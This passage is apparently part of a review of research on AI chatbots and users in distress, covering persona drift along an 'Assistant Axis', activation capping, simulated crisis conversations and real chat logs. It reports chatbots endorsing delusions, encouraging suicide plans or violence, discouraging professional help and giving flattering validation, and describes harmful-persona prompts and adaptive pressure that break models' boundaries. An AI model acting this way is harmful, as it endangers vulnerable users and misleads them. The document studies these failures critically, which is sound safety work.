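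Lu and colleagues set τ near the assistant's typical position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful character and then ask that character for something harmful. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

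Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models in the study, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of the prompts working. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ by trying many combinations on the same tests, which probably makes the best combination look slightly better than it is.

Capping gives better evidence than the correlation that drift contributes to harm, because preventing drift would have changed nothing if drift were only a by-product of conversations that lead to harm for some other reason. Lu and colleagues also replayed the case studies with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen still offered the isolated user emotional support, but now encouraged contact with other people. Llama recognised the other user's messages as signs of serious distress.

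The lost-character account predicts this, since restoring the character should remove the compliance and leave the warmth. But the researchers replayed only a few conversations, gave no failure rates over repeated runs, and did not score how warm the capped replies were.

The axis may capture caution as well as character. Assistants are more careful than pirates and demons, so capping may work by making the model more careful rather than by restoring the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues think the assistant end encodes some of the model's default harmlessness.

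But steering towards the assistant could also change a model's answer without making it refuse. When Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Comparing the effects of capping and an equally strong push towards refusal in emotional conversations would help to separate the two explanations.

### Kindness at the assistant end

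The first result that casts doubt on the single-disposition hypothesis comes from base models. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis they had taken from trained models. Because base models only continue text, the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers with supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as "friendly", "kind" or "helpful". Steering trained models in the same direction makes them less harmful. If one tendency produced both warmth and harmful compliance, steering that brings out kindness should have made these models more harmful.

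*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that the assistant inherits its traits from earlier characters. It found that directions for character traits appear very early in pre-training and that directions taken from a base model can still steer the finished assistant.

The results conflict with the hypothesis only to a limited extent, because of how Lu and colleagues measured harm. Complying in their tests usually meant playing a villain, which a kind character has an obvious reason to refuse. That character might also refuse to help with ransomware but still tell Ruth that leaving her clinic was brave. And a base model that describes itself as friendly would not necessarily write warmly to her.

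Lu and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. The first component ran roughly from calm and conscientious to impulsive. In all three models, "empathetic" was among the traits that best marked one end of the third component, so a model can become more or less empathetic without moving much along the first. In Gemma and Qwen, "accommodating" was at the same end as "empathetic", as the shared-source account predicts. The division between components was less clean in Llama, whose first component had "supportive" and "diplomatic" at one end and "petty" and "bitter" at the other.

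A model also seems to keep validating users' emotions when it plays a different character. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the small model Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many narrow features. They found one feature that makes the model validate and comfort the user. It was active in at least 99.5% of samples, whether the model was the ordinary assistant or played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. If a model validates feelings in every character, validation alone can't explain why some characters do more harm. However, all the users in this dataset were expressing emotions, and the replies were only 50 tokens long, a few sentences at most.

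A defender of the single-disposition hypothesis could reply that drift changes the kind of warmth a model shows. Counsellors and teachers are near the assistant end, and their kindness has professional limits. In Gemma, "romantic" is one of the five roles furthest from that end. Qwen's promise to the isolated user was affectionate, and in that conversation affection and harmful validation grew together. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis from warmth in general to intimacy. Under the narrower hypothesis, a company could train its assistant to be kind in the way a good nurse is without expecting more harm.

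### Whether trust builds up

The second awkward result concerns the speed of drift. If rapport makes a model more compliant, compliance should presumably increase gradually, as it would over Ruth's three months of conversations. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used them to predict the model's position in its next reply and the change from its position in the previous one.

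Their predictions accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position (R² of 0.53–0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how much that position changed (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. If they are right, what Ruth wrote tonight would affect her assistant's drift much more than what she wrote on earlier evenings.

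The contrast between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replies about code have a position of about 10 and replies about grief a position of about 4, with some random variation. A message would predict the position well because it shows whether the conversation is about code or grief, but it would predict the change badly because the change between two replies about grief is mostly random.

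If growing trust also lowers the position by 0.2 every turn, it will have lowered it by 2.8 points by turn 15. But this effect is the same every turn, whatever the user writes, so the message is still a poor predictor of change. An R² of 0.10 is therefore compatible with slow accumulation.

The high R² for position is better evidence against it, but the latest message may itself reflect much of the conversation so far, since someone who has confided in an assistant for twelve turns writes differently from someone who has just arrived. A clean test would be to send the same message after different histories.

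One case study suggests that drift can reverse. A prompt had made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information, and it readily gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions about research and investing, and Qwen moved back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. The earlier conversation was still in its context, so a long history of compliance had not made the change in character permanent.

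Other researchers have found that conversation history does matter. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly pressed models for harmful content. GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies fell from 90% at the first turn to 28% at the deepest turn in one set of conversations, and from 100% to 38% in another. After 30 to 40 turns, the user's messages had become safer, but the model's replies did not recover. The latest message alone can't explain this, although the study does not attribute it solely to the accumulated conversation.

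Real conversation histories give a similar result for at least one commercial model. *DelusionEval* (2026) replays conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. According to the project's Stanford page, GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-related behaviour when it received more of the history.

A longer history can also make a model safer. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one a day, from a simulated user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Some models began treating the situation as a clinical problem within a week, several did so only after three weeks, and four never did. Each new message could lead a model to go along with the delusions, but it also added evidence that something was wrong.

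None of these experiments isolates rapport. In their main simulations, Lu and colleagues told the models playing the users not to be polite, to keep pleasantries to a minimum and usually to write no more than two sentences. The models they tested drifted with very little friendliness from the user, so affection is evidently not required, though it could still have a large effect. *CoMPASS* (2026) comes closer to Ruth's situation, with simulated users who try to form a bond with the model over up to 12 turns. It scores how far each reply accepts the bond. Measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis in the same conversations would help show whether closeness causes drift.

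### Repeating the work in other models and languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis again in Qwen 3 32B, using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one, about as close as two runs of their own procedure were to each other. They also confirmed that steering along the axis affects harmful compliance. They prompted the model to play an unscrupulous character, made harmful requests in nine languages, and counted the replies that gave clear and useful help. Steering towards the assistant reduced the share of such replies from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%.

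The axis varied considerably between languages. Its similarity to the English axis was 0.91 in Spanish but 0.38 in Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state was below the floor that Lu and colleagues set for English. A company that applied this floor in every language would alter normal replies in those 30 as well as stop drift.

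Danilov and colleagues extended the idea to smaller models. They found features that are active when Gemma plays a role or writes fiction, but seldom when it acts as the ordinary assistant. One of these was active in 4% of assistant samples overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress and 16% where the user expressed anger. In some of these replies, the assistant became theatrical and wrote stage directions. In a test over several turns, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B shifted into it gradually. The speed of drift may therefore differ between models, which is another reason not to generalise from the R² figures. Danilov and colleagues did not test whether these replies were more harmful.

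Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight axis is also a simplification. *PersonaManifold* (2026) mapped about 2,000 characters in three models and found that they lie on a curved surface. Two models at the same position on the axis may therefore be playing very different characters, as the angel and the demon were.

The larger limitation is that the three models Lu and colleagues tested differ from the assistants that most people confide in. None was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. AI models also played the users, and a real person in distress may write quite differently. Measuring drift directly requires access to a model's activations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give the public that access for their main assistants, so outside researchers have to infer drift from the replies.

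## Simulated conversations with users in crisis

Recruiting people in crisis to test chatbots would be unethical, so researchers have language models play the users. Five such studies since late 2025 suggest that a chatbot can do a lot of harm without being warm. They can't show whether rapport makes the harm worse, because none varied rapport independently of other factors.

### Friendly and hostile characters

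*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared eight chatbots as they were available to the public in mid-2026. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, has six simulated users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each appears at two stages of a suicidal crisis, ideation (thinking about suicide without a plan) and planning (having a plan). The open model Gemma 3 27B played each user in ten 20-turn conversations per stage with each chatbot, for a total of 960 conversations.

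GPT-5.4 then flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, discouraging professional help or endorsing a plan. One reply could receive several flags. Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and general assistants 5.0. Among the general assistants, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, GPT-5.5 2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4.6, but xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, the same as the companion app Replika. Without Grok, the general assistants would have averaged about 2.7.

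Companion apps differ from general assistants in their models, instructions and filters as well as their warmth, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of warmth. Character.AI allows a closer comparison, because it hosts many characters that run on the same model. Liao and colleagues tested three of these characters, "Best Friend", "Therapist" and "Bully Cheerleader". The table gives average flags per conversation, with Replika for comparison. Harmful compliance is the sum of four kinds of flag: affirming hopeless beliefs as true, presenting suicide as peaceful or normal, endorsing or helping with a plan, and giving information about methods.

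| Chatbot | Stage | All flags | Shaming | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Friend | Ideation | 10.6 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Best Friend | Planning | 21.2 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Therapist | Ideation | 12.2 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Therapist | Planning | 17.9 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Bully Cheerleader | Ideation | 14.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Bully Cheerleader | Planning | 19.7 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Replika | Ideation | 6.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
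| Replika | Planning | 18.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

Over both stages the bully averaged 17.3 flags and the friend 15.9, so a chatbot doesn't have to be friendly to do this much harm. With users who had a plan, the friend was flagged for harmful compliance nearly twice as often as the bully, as the single-disposition hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis also predicts that a hostile character will rarely comply with anyone, and the bully averaged almost six of these flags per conversation.

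These characters are a rough test of warmth, because the researchers did not measure how warm the replies were. The bully shamed users much less at the planning stage, so it may have gone along with them mainly when it was no longer hostile. The therapist answered one man's first mention of suicidal thoughts with contempt. In some of the friend's worst replies, the model narrated a story about a character called Marcus who was listening to the user. The model may have been continuing a dark story, which would fit persona drift better than excessive kindness.

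GPT-5.4 also counted protective behaviours. At the ideation stage, it flagged listening without judgement 11.3 times per conversation for general assistants and 6.8 times for companion apps. General assistants referred the user to crisis help in 83% of these conversations, and companion apps in 5%. The safer group was also more empathetic, the opposite of what one would expect if empathy and harmful compliance came from the same tendency. However, better models may simply be both more empathetic and safer.

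Failure to notice the danger explains only some of the harm. Grok fully recognised the risk in every ideation conversation and in 70% of planning conversations, yet its flags rose from 8.9 in ideation to 15.1 in planning. About two-thirds of its planning flags were for discouraging professional help or presenting itself as better than the people in the user's life. Failure to notice the danger fits the Character.AI results better. Its characters fully recognised the risk in 62–88% of ideation conversations but only 17–28% of planning conversations, and their harmful compliance rose as recognition fell.

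### When the user is in more danger

In MIRROR-Eval, some chatbots received fewer flags as the user's danger increased, while others received more. GPT-5.5's flags fell from 3.0 at the ideation stage to 1.3 at the planning stage, and Gemini's also fell, but flags rose for Grok and all four companion chatbots. Every conversation had 20 turns, so length can't explain the difference. Part of the rise follows from how the flags are defined, since a chatbot cannot endorse a specific plan before the user has one. But the companion chatbots also discouraged professional care far more often at the planning stage than at the ideation stage (5.8 flags per conversation against 2.0), which a chatbot can do whether or not the user has a plan.

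In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found a similar split. They started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and circumstances. It then wrote the user's messages in advance, with the user's condition worsening over three to five clinical stages. Four models answered these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

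The three mainstream models mostly became safer as the danger became explicit. Between the first and fourth stages, the share of replies that made matters worse fell from 21% to 7% for GPT-5, from 51% to 32% for Gemma 3 and from 41% to 26% for Llama 4 Maverick. It rose from 55% to 61% for Euryale, a community-made model that people often use for companionship and role-play. Only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage, where Gemma, Llama and Euryale did worse than at the fourth.

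The paper emphasises that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages, but this is less striking than it sounds because those stages make up 12 of the 24 across the six conditions. If each stage has about the same number of messages, about half of all replies come from the first two stages.

The judge also read a description of how each scenario would end. In one scenario, a young girl thanks the chatbot for remembering her puppy's name and calls it her secret best friend. A cheerful reply looks harmless without the knowledge that she will become unable to cope without the chatbot. The judge may therefore have counted some early replies as harmful only because of how the scenario ends.

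Replika did badly on a subject much like Ruth's. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash play nine people with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, or with misogynistic "incel" beliefs. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate peaked at 62.5% in two of the scenarios about eating disorders. It was 46.9% when the depressed users talked about withdrawing from other people. Replika told one of them, "You don't need anyone else." The rate was 6.2% when they expressed passive suicidal thoughts and zero when the thoughts were active. Each scenario's rate is based on only about 30 replies.

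In this study, Replika therefore became safer as the danger grew, but in MIRROR-Eval it became much less safe. The app may have changed between the studies, or the two sets of users may have asked for different things. Juneja and Lomidze found that the user's request makes a large difference. Of the replies to messages that stated an intention to do something risky or asked for help with it, 65.8% were harmful, compared with 21.4% of replies to messages that only disclosed risky behaviour. Replika's developer may have trained it to respond carefully to talk of suicide but not to question a user who doesn't want to see anyone.

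### When the conversation goes on for longer

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' boundaries weaken gradually during a conversation. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. A conversation ended as soon as the tested model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that nothing would go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist or condoning self-harm.

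In one version, the patients followed a script with six turns of everyday talk to build rapport, six of small unusual requests and eight of heavy pressure. Models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of these conversations, at turn 9.21 on average. In the other version, GPT-5.2 analyzed each reply and exploited any weakness it found. The failure rate was almost the same, at 88%, but failures came earlier, at turn 4.64 on average.

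The average failure coming at turn 9 does not by itself show that assistants become less safe as a conversation goes on. If the risk of failure were a constant 9.8% per turn, about 87% of conversations would still fail within 20 turns, at turn 7.3 on average. The actual average was somewhat later, as expected when the heaviest pressure comes in the last eight turns.

The same calculation for the second version also gives an average of about turn 7, so the risk was highest near the start. This may be partly because the weakest combinations of model and patient failed first. Still, pressure aimed at the model's last reply broke its boundaries sooner than a slow build-up of trust did. However, Cheng and colleagues mention that in pilot tests, models tended to refuse extreme requests made at the very beginning, which suggests that some earlier conversation helps the user get such requests accepted.

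About half of the failures were excessive reassurance, such as telling an anxious person that they would definitely be fine. This tells people what they want to hear, but it is very different from helping Ruth leave her clinic. Models condoned self-harm much less often.

Safety can also recover late in a conversation. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, sent three OpenAI models the same user messages in 14 emotional scenarios of ten turns, and ran each scenario five times. The user discloses a problem, presses for advice, becomes attached to the assistant at turns 6 and 7, and then moves towards a resolution. Safety scores were generally lowest at turns 6 and 7 and recovered over the last three turns. The conversation was longer by then, so length alone can't have caused the dip. Attachment might have caused it, but the user's distress signals were also strongest around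 those turns.

In one of the worst failures, a 17-year-old disclosed a history of self-harm, and GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis averaged 3.6 out of 10 at turns 2 and 3. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8 in the same scenario.

Outside emotional conversations, a longer history can even make models safer. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks for users, and most behaved more safely after some earlier context than with none. Ordinary task requests helped the most. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that practical requests tended to prevent persona drift.

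### Empathy and crisis detection

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. In response, Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, using an automated tool that scores replies from 1 to 10.

| Score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
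| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. Crisis detection improved, but advice safety fell because the newer models more often gave advice they should have left to a professional. If the missed-danger account is right, developers should be able to improve recognition without making a model colder, and the first two rows fit that prediction. The third row shows that a model can recognise a crisis and still respond badly.

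The empathy result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers instructed all three models to "be warm", which may have evened out their natural differences, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences to show. Users who missed GPT-4o may have missed something the tool does not measure. The first author founded the company that makes the tool, and the researchers did not compare its scores with human ratings.

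### Why length, severity and closeness are hard to separate

In most of these studies, at least two of the three possible causes change together or one does not change at all:

| Study | Length | Severity | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Fixed at 20 turns | Differs between the two stages | Differs only with the product or character |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Grows | Grows with length | Grows with length in some scenarios |
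| Juneja and Lomidze | Up to 15 turns per scenario | Differs between scenarios | High from the start for every user |
| Cheng and colleagues | Grows | Pressure grows with length | Grows with length |
| Keeman and Keeman | Grows | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |

Juneja and Lomidze set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend and had every user spend 40 exchanges getting to know it before the test began. This makes the conversations more realistic, but the study had no comparison group of users who barely knew Replika, so it cannot show how the romance affected the results.

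When all three causes grow together, an experiment reveals only their sum:

change in harm per turn = effect of length + effect of severity + effect of closeness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of harmful replies rises by 2 percentage points per turn. The length of the conversation might account for the whole rise. But the results would look the same if closeness added 5 points and the growing danger removed 3 by making the model more careful.

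The effects can also offset each other. GPT-5 became safer as the case-based scenarios went on, but growing closeness could still have been making it less safe if the explicit danger had a larger opposite effect. A fall in harm over a conversation is therefore not evidence that rapport is harmless.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of rapport, researchers would send the same final message after conversations that differ only in how close the user and the assistant have become. For example, Ruth could have two histories of 30 exchanges each, with the same facts in the same order, including her depression, the clinic and her friends' Sunday calls. The assistant would give the same advice in both, in about the same number of words.

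In the close history, she and the assistant would write fondly to each other and recall earlier evenings, while in the distant one they would be polite and businesslike. Both histories would end with her identically worded request for the cancellation note.

The researchers should write both histories in advance. If the model wrote its own side, it might agree with Ruth more often in the close history, so her last request would follow more agreement as well as more affection. They would score the final reply for warmth and, separately, for agreement, endorsement and help.

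Two more histories would help explain any difference, one in which Ruth is affectionate and the assistant is brisk, and one in which Ruth is brisk and the assistant is affectionate. Models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. If compliance rose only when the assistant's earlier replies were affectionate, the model might be imitating those replies rather than responding to Ruth's trust. Shorter versions of each history would show whether closeness matters more in long conversations.

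The experiment would need about 290 replies for each history to detect a rise in compliance from 20% to 30% by conventional statistical standards. MIRROR-Eval ran each combination of user, stage and chatbot ten times. The experiment would also need several users besides Ruth, since a peculiarity of one story might affect the result.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) has the closest design. It interviewed models about themselves and independently varied whether the interview was framed as therapy, whether the interviewer was warm or neutral, and whether the model could see its earlier answers, with 25 sessions for each of the eight combinations. Seeing earlier answers strengthened the patterns in how the models described themselves, while a warmer interviewer made Gemini disclose less. The study measured self-description rather than harmful compliance, but it shows that researchers can vary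 warmth and conversation history separately.

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* is closer in subject because it tests whether a model will agree to substitute for human help once trust has grown. However, it compares spoken and written replies, not close and distant relationships.

### Simulated users and model judges

A simulated user's behaviour depends on what its designers want. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it would stay in character on dangerous subjects. A second copy of the model checked each message and sent about a quarter back for rewriting because they did not fit the character or the scenario. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) kept revising its simulated clients until the model playing the counsellor failed, which happened in 91–99.7% of attempts across eight models. This result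 shows that failures exist but tells us almost nothing about how often ordinary users encounter them.

Simulated users who react to an app's replies also amplify small differences between apps. If a companion app encourages a user's hopelessness early on, the user may write something darker, which gives the app more chances to produce replies that are flagged. MIRROR-Eval's totals may partly reflect this feedback. Scripted users avoid this problem, but their crisis worsens however good the replies are, whereas a real person's might not.

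The judges are language models too, and researchers have seldom checked them thoroughly. Six experts reviewed the definitions of MIRROR-Eval's flags but did not check whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the conversations. GPT-5.4 may also favour GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. In the Replika study, GPT-5 agreed with human labels of harm on 86.8% of a sample of 250 replies. Labelling every reply harmless would have achieved about 85% agreement, because only about 15% of all replies were harmful.

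Closeness is probably the hardest thing to simulate. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), which tracked the emotions of simulated people seeking help, warns against equating feelings inferred from their text with measured human states. Gemma can write that a widow has come to depend on Replika, but no dependence has built up over months. The chatbot receives only text in either case, so the simulation would be adequate if Gemma wrote what a real widow would after three months of evenings with Replika, but only real conversations can show whether it does.

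## What conversations with real users show

Logs from real users can contain months of closeness with an assistant, which simulated conversations lack. Most of this evidence is observational, because nobody assigned the users to a warm or a cold assistant. Warmth and harmful compliance occur together in some of the worst cases, but the logs also contain a great deal of warmth and flattery without any encouragement of self-harm.

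### Nineteen logs from people who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who, according to them or their families, were psychologically harmed while using chatbots. Some had answered the researchers' survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for 12%.

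They defined 28 behaviours and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark which ones each message contained. On average, more than 70% of the chatbot messages in a participant's conversations were sycophantic, but that figure combines very different behaviours. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of messages, attached grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, and summarised what the user had just written in 36.3%. Under the stricter rule that Li and colleagues proposed, a summary would not count as sycophancy, and encouragement would count only if it made the chatbot less honest. Behaviours that clearly count as sycophancy were less common. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of messages and dismissed contrary evidence in about 3%.

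Gemini also applied some labels too often. Human raters agreed with 15 of the 18 affirmation labels sampled, but only 4 of the 13 grand significance labels.

The results on crises come from far fewer messages. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The table shows how often chatbots responded in each way, and one message can count in more than one row.

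| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(The paper's text gives 17% in one place for encouraging violence, but its figure and a later summary by Moore and colleagues both give 33.3%.)

If a single disposition made chatbots both validate feelings and go along with plans, the two behaviors should vary together. In these conversations, chatbots acknowledged feelings about equally often whether the subject was self-harm or violence, but they encouraged violence more than three times as often as self-harm. Developers may have trained them more on suicide than on violence. If so, training on a particular danger can reduce harmful compliance without making a model less warm, which counts against the single-disposition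 hypothesis.

This comparison is uncertain, though. Human raters checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as encouraging self-harm and ten it had labelled as encouraging violence, and agreed with three labels in each group. If the labels behind the table were no more accurate, the true rates of encouragement would be about 3% for self-harm and 10% for violence. The table's labels may be more accurate, because a reply to someone who has just mentioned suicide is easier to interpret. But only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages and two wrote five or more violent ones, so the table may mostly describe a few people's conversations.

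### Romantic talk and long conversations

Every participant expressed friendship or love for the chatbot. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. But users were only 0.4 times as likely as usual to endorse a delusion in those messages.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. They fitted an equation of this form to the messages, once for each behaviour:

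log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the behaviour is present, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The exponential of b is the expected remaining length of a conversation with the behaviour, divided by the expected remaining length without it. If an ordinary message halfway through a conversation is followed by 20 more on average, a declaration of love at the same point would be followed by more than 40.

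The result means that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but it does not establish that romance keeps people talking. If two messages are both halfway through their conversations and one has twice as many messages still to come, its conversation is twice as long overall. Romance may prolong conversations, or people may declare love only after hours of talking. The equation also does not compare a person's romantic conversations with their other ones, so the participants who fell in love may have written at length about everything.

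A more direct test of intimacy would be to check whether chatbots encouraged self-harm more often after romantic messages, but 69 suicidal messages from so few people are too little data to tell.

Choosing people because they came to harm creates a larger problem. We can't tell from such a sample how often chatbots harm their users, or even whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in others. ChatGPT may have affirmed contented users just as often, in 65% of its messages. The sample also leaves out cases where warmth helped, because someone a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor had no reason to answer the survey. People who still believed their delusions probably didn't answer it either.

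*DelusionEval*, which replays such users' conversations, used 677 test histories and found that newer chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals. The problem has therefore outlasted the original models, but this study also doesn't show how many people encounter it.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations, not selected for harm, from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

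About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Where this potential was moderate or severe, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

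These rates are per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who started a new one every evening for three months, as Ruth might, would have about a 7% chance of at least one severe distortion of belief. But the risk varies greatly between users. Most people's would be lower than 7%, and that of someone as isolated as Ruth would probably be higher.

The study also found that the more attached a user was to the AI, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential and showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. This would be expected if closeness makes an assistant more compliant, but attached users may also be more vulnerable or ask for reassurance more often. The same model rated both attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so a conversation that looked worrying in one respect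 may have received a higher rating in the other. Because the researchers analysed each conversation separately, they could not follow users as their attachment grew.

Some of the conversations resemble Ruth's request for a message to her friends. Claude wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, users sent them, and some immediately expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs of users acting against their values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This kind of harm can occur without flattery or affection, when the assistant writes the message a user asks for.

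OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week, according to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). That would be about 1.35 million of its 900 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't measure how ChatGPT replies, but even a small failure rate would affect many of these people.

### What flattering advice does to people

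Sycophancy can also affect people who are not in crisis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers with human judgements, using the idea of social sycophancy that Cheng had helped to introduce. The models were given 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts (including self-harm), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong.

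In response to the requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was 0% because the researchers had chosen posts that the forum condemned. Any disagreement with the forum therefore made the models look more sycophantic than people.

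The figure for harmful acts counts only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the act. A typical model gave such a reply to about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements and took no clear side on the rest. It therefore explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten, which is still a poor result.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The flattering version of the AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

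| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare participants who received endorsement with those who received criticism. Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than endorsement making them less so.

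The experiment that varied tone best separates warmth from agreement. Its 804 participants read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement changed how participants judged themselves, but tone had no significant effect, alone or in combination with endorsement. At least in a single exchange, a neutral reply that takes the user's side seems to do about as much damage as a warm one that does so.

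This experiment tested how replies affect people, so it cannot show whether training a model for warmth makes it endorse more. It also cannot show how tone affects people over months, because participants read only one reply, from an assistant they had no history with. But making ChatGPT brisker without making it less agreeable would probably do little to protect people from bad advice.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9–15% higher. They also reported 6–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments on a further risk, that other people start to feel like hard work after an agreeable AI. That would give someone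 like Ruth another reason to stop answering her friends.

### When developers train on users' approval

If people give higher ratings to replies that take their side, training on those ratings can make a model more agreeable, as Shapira and colleagues' theorem predicts. This seems to have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

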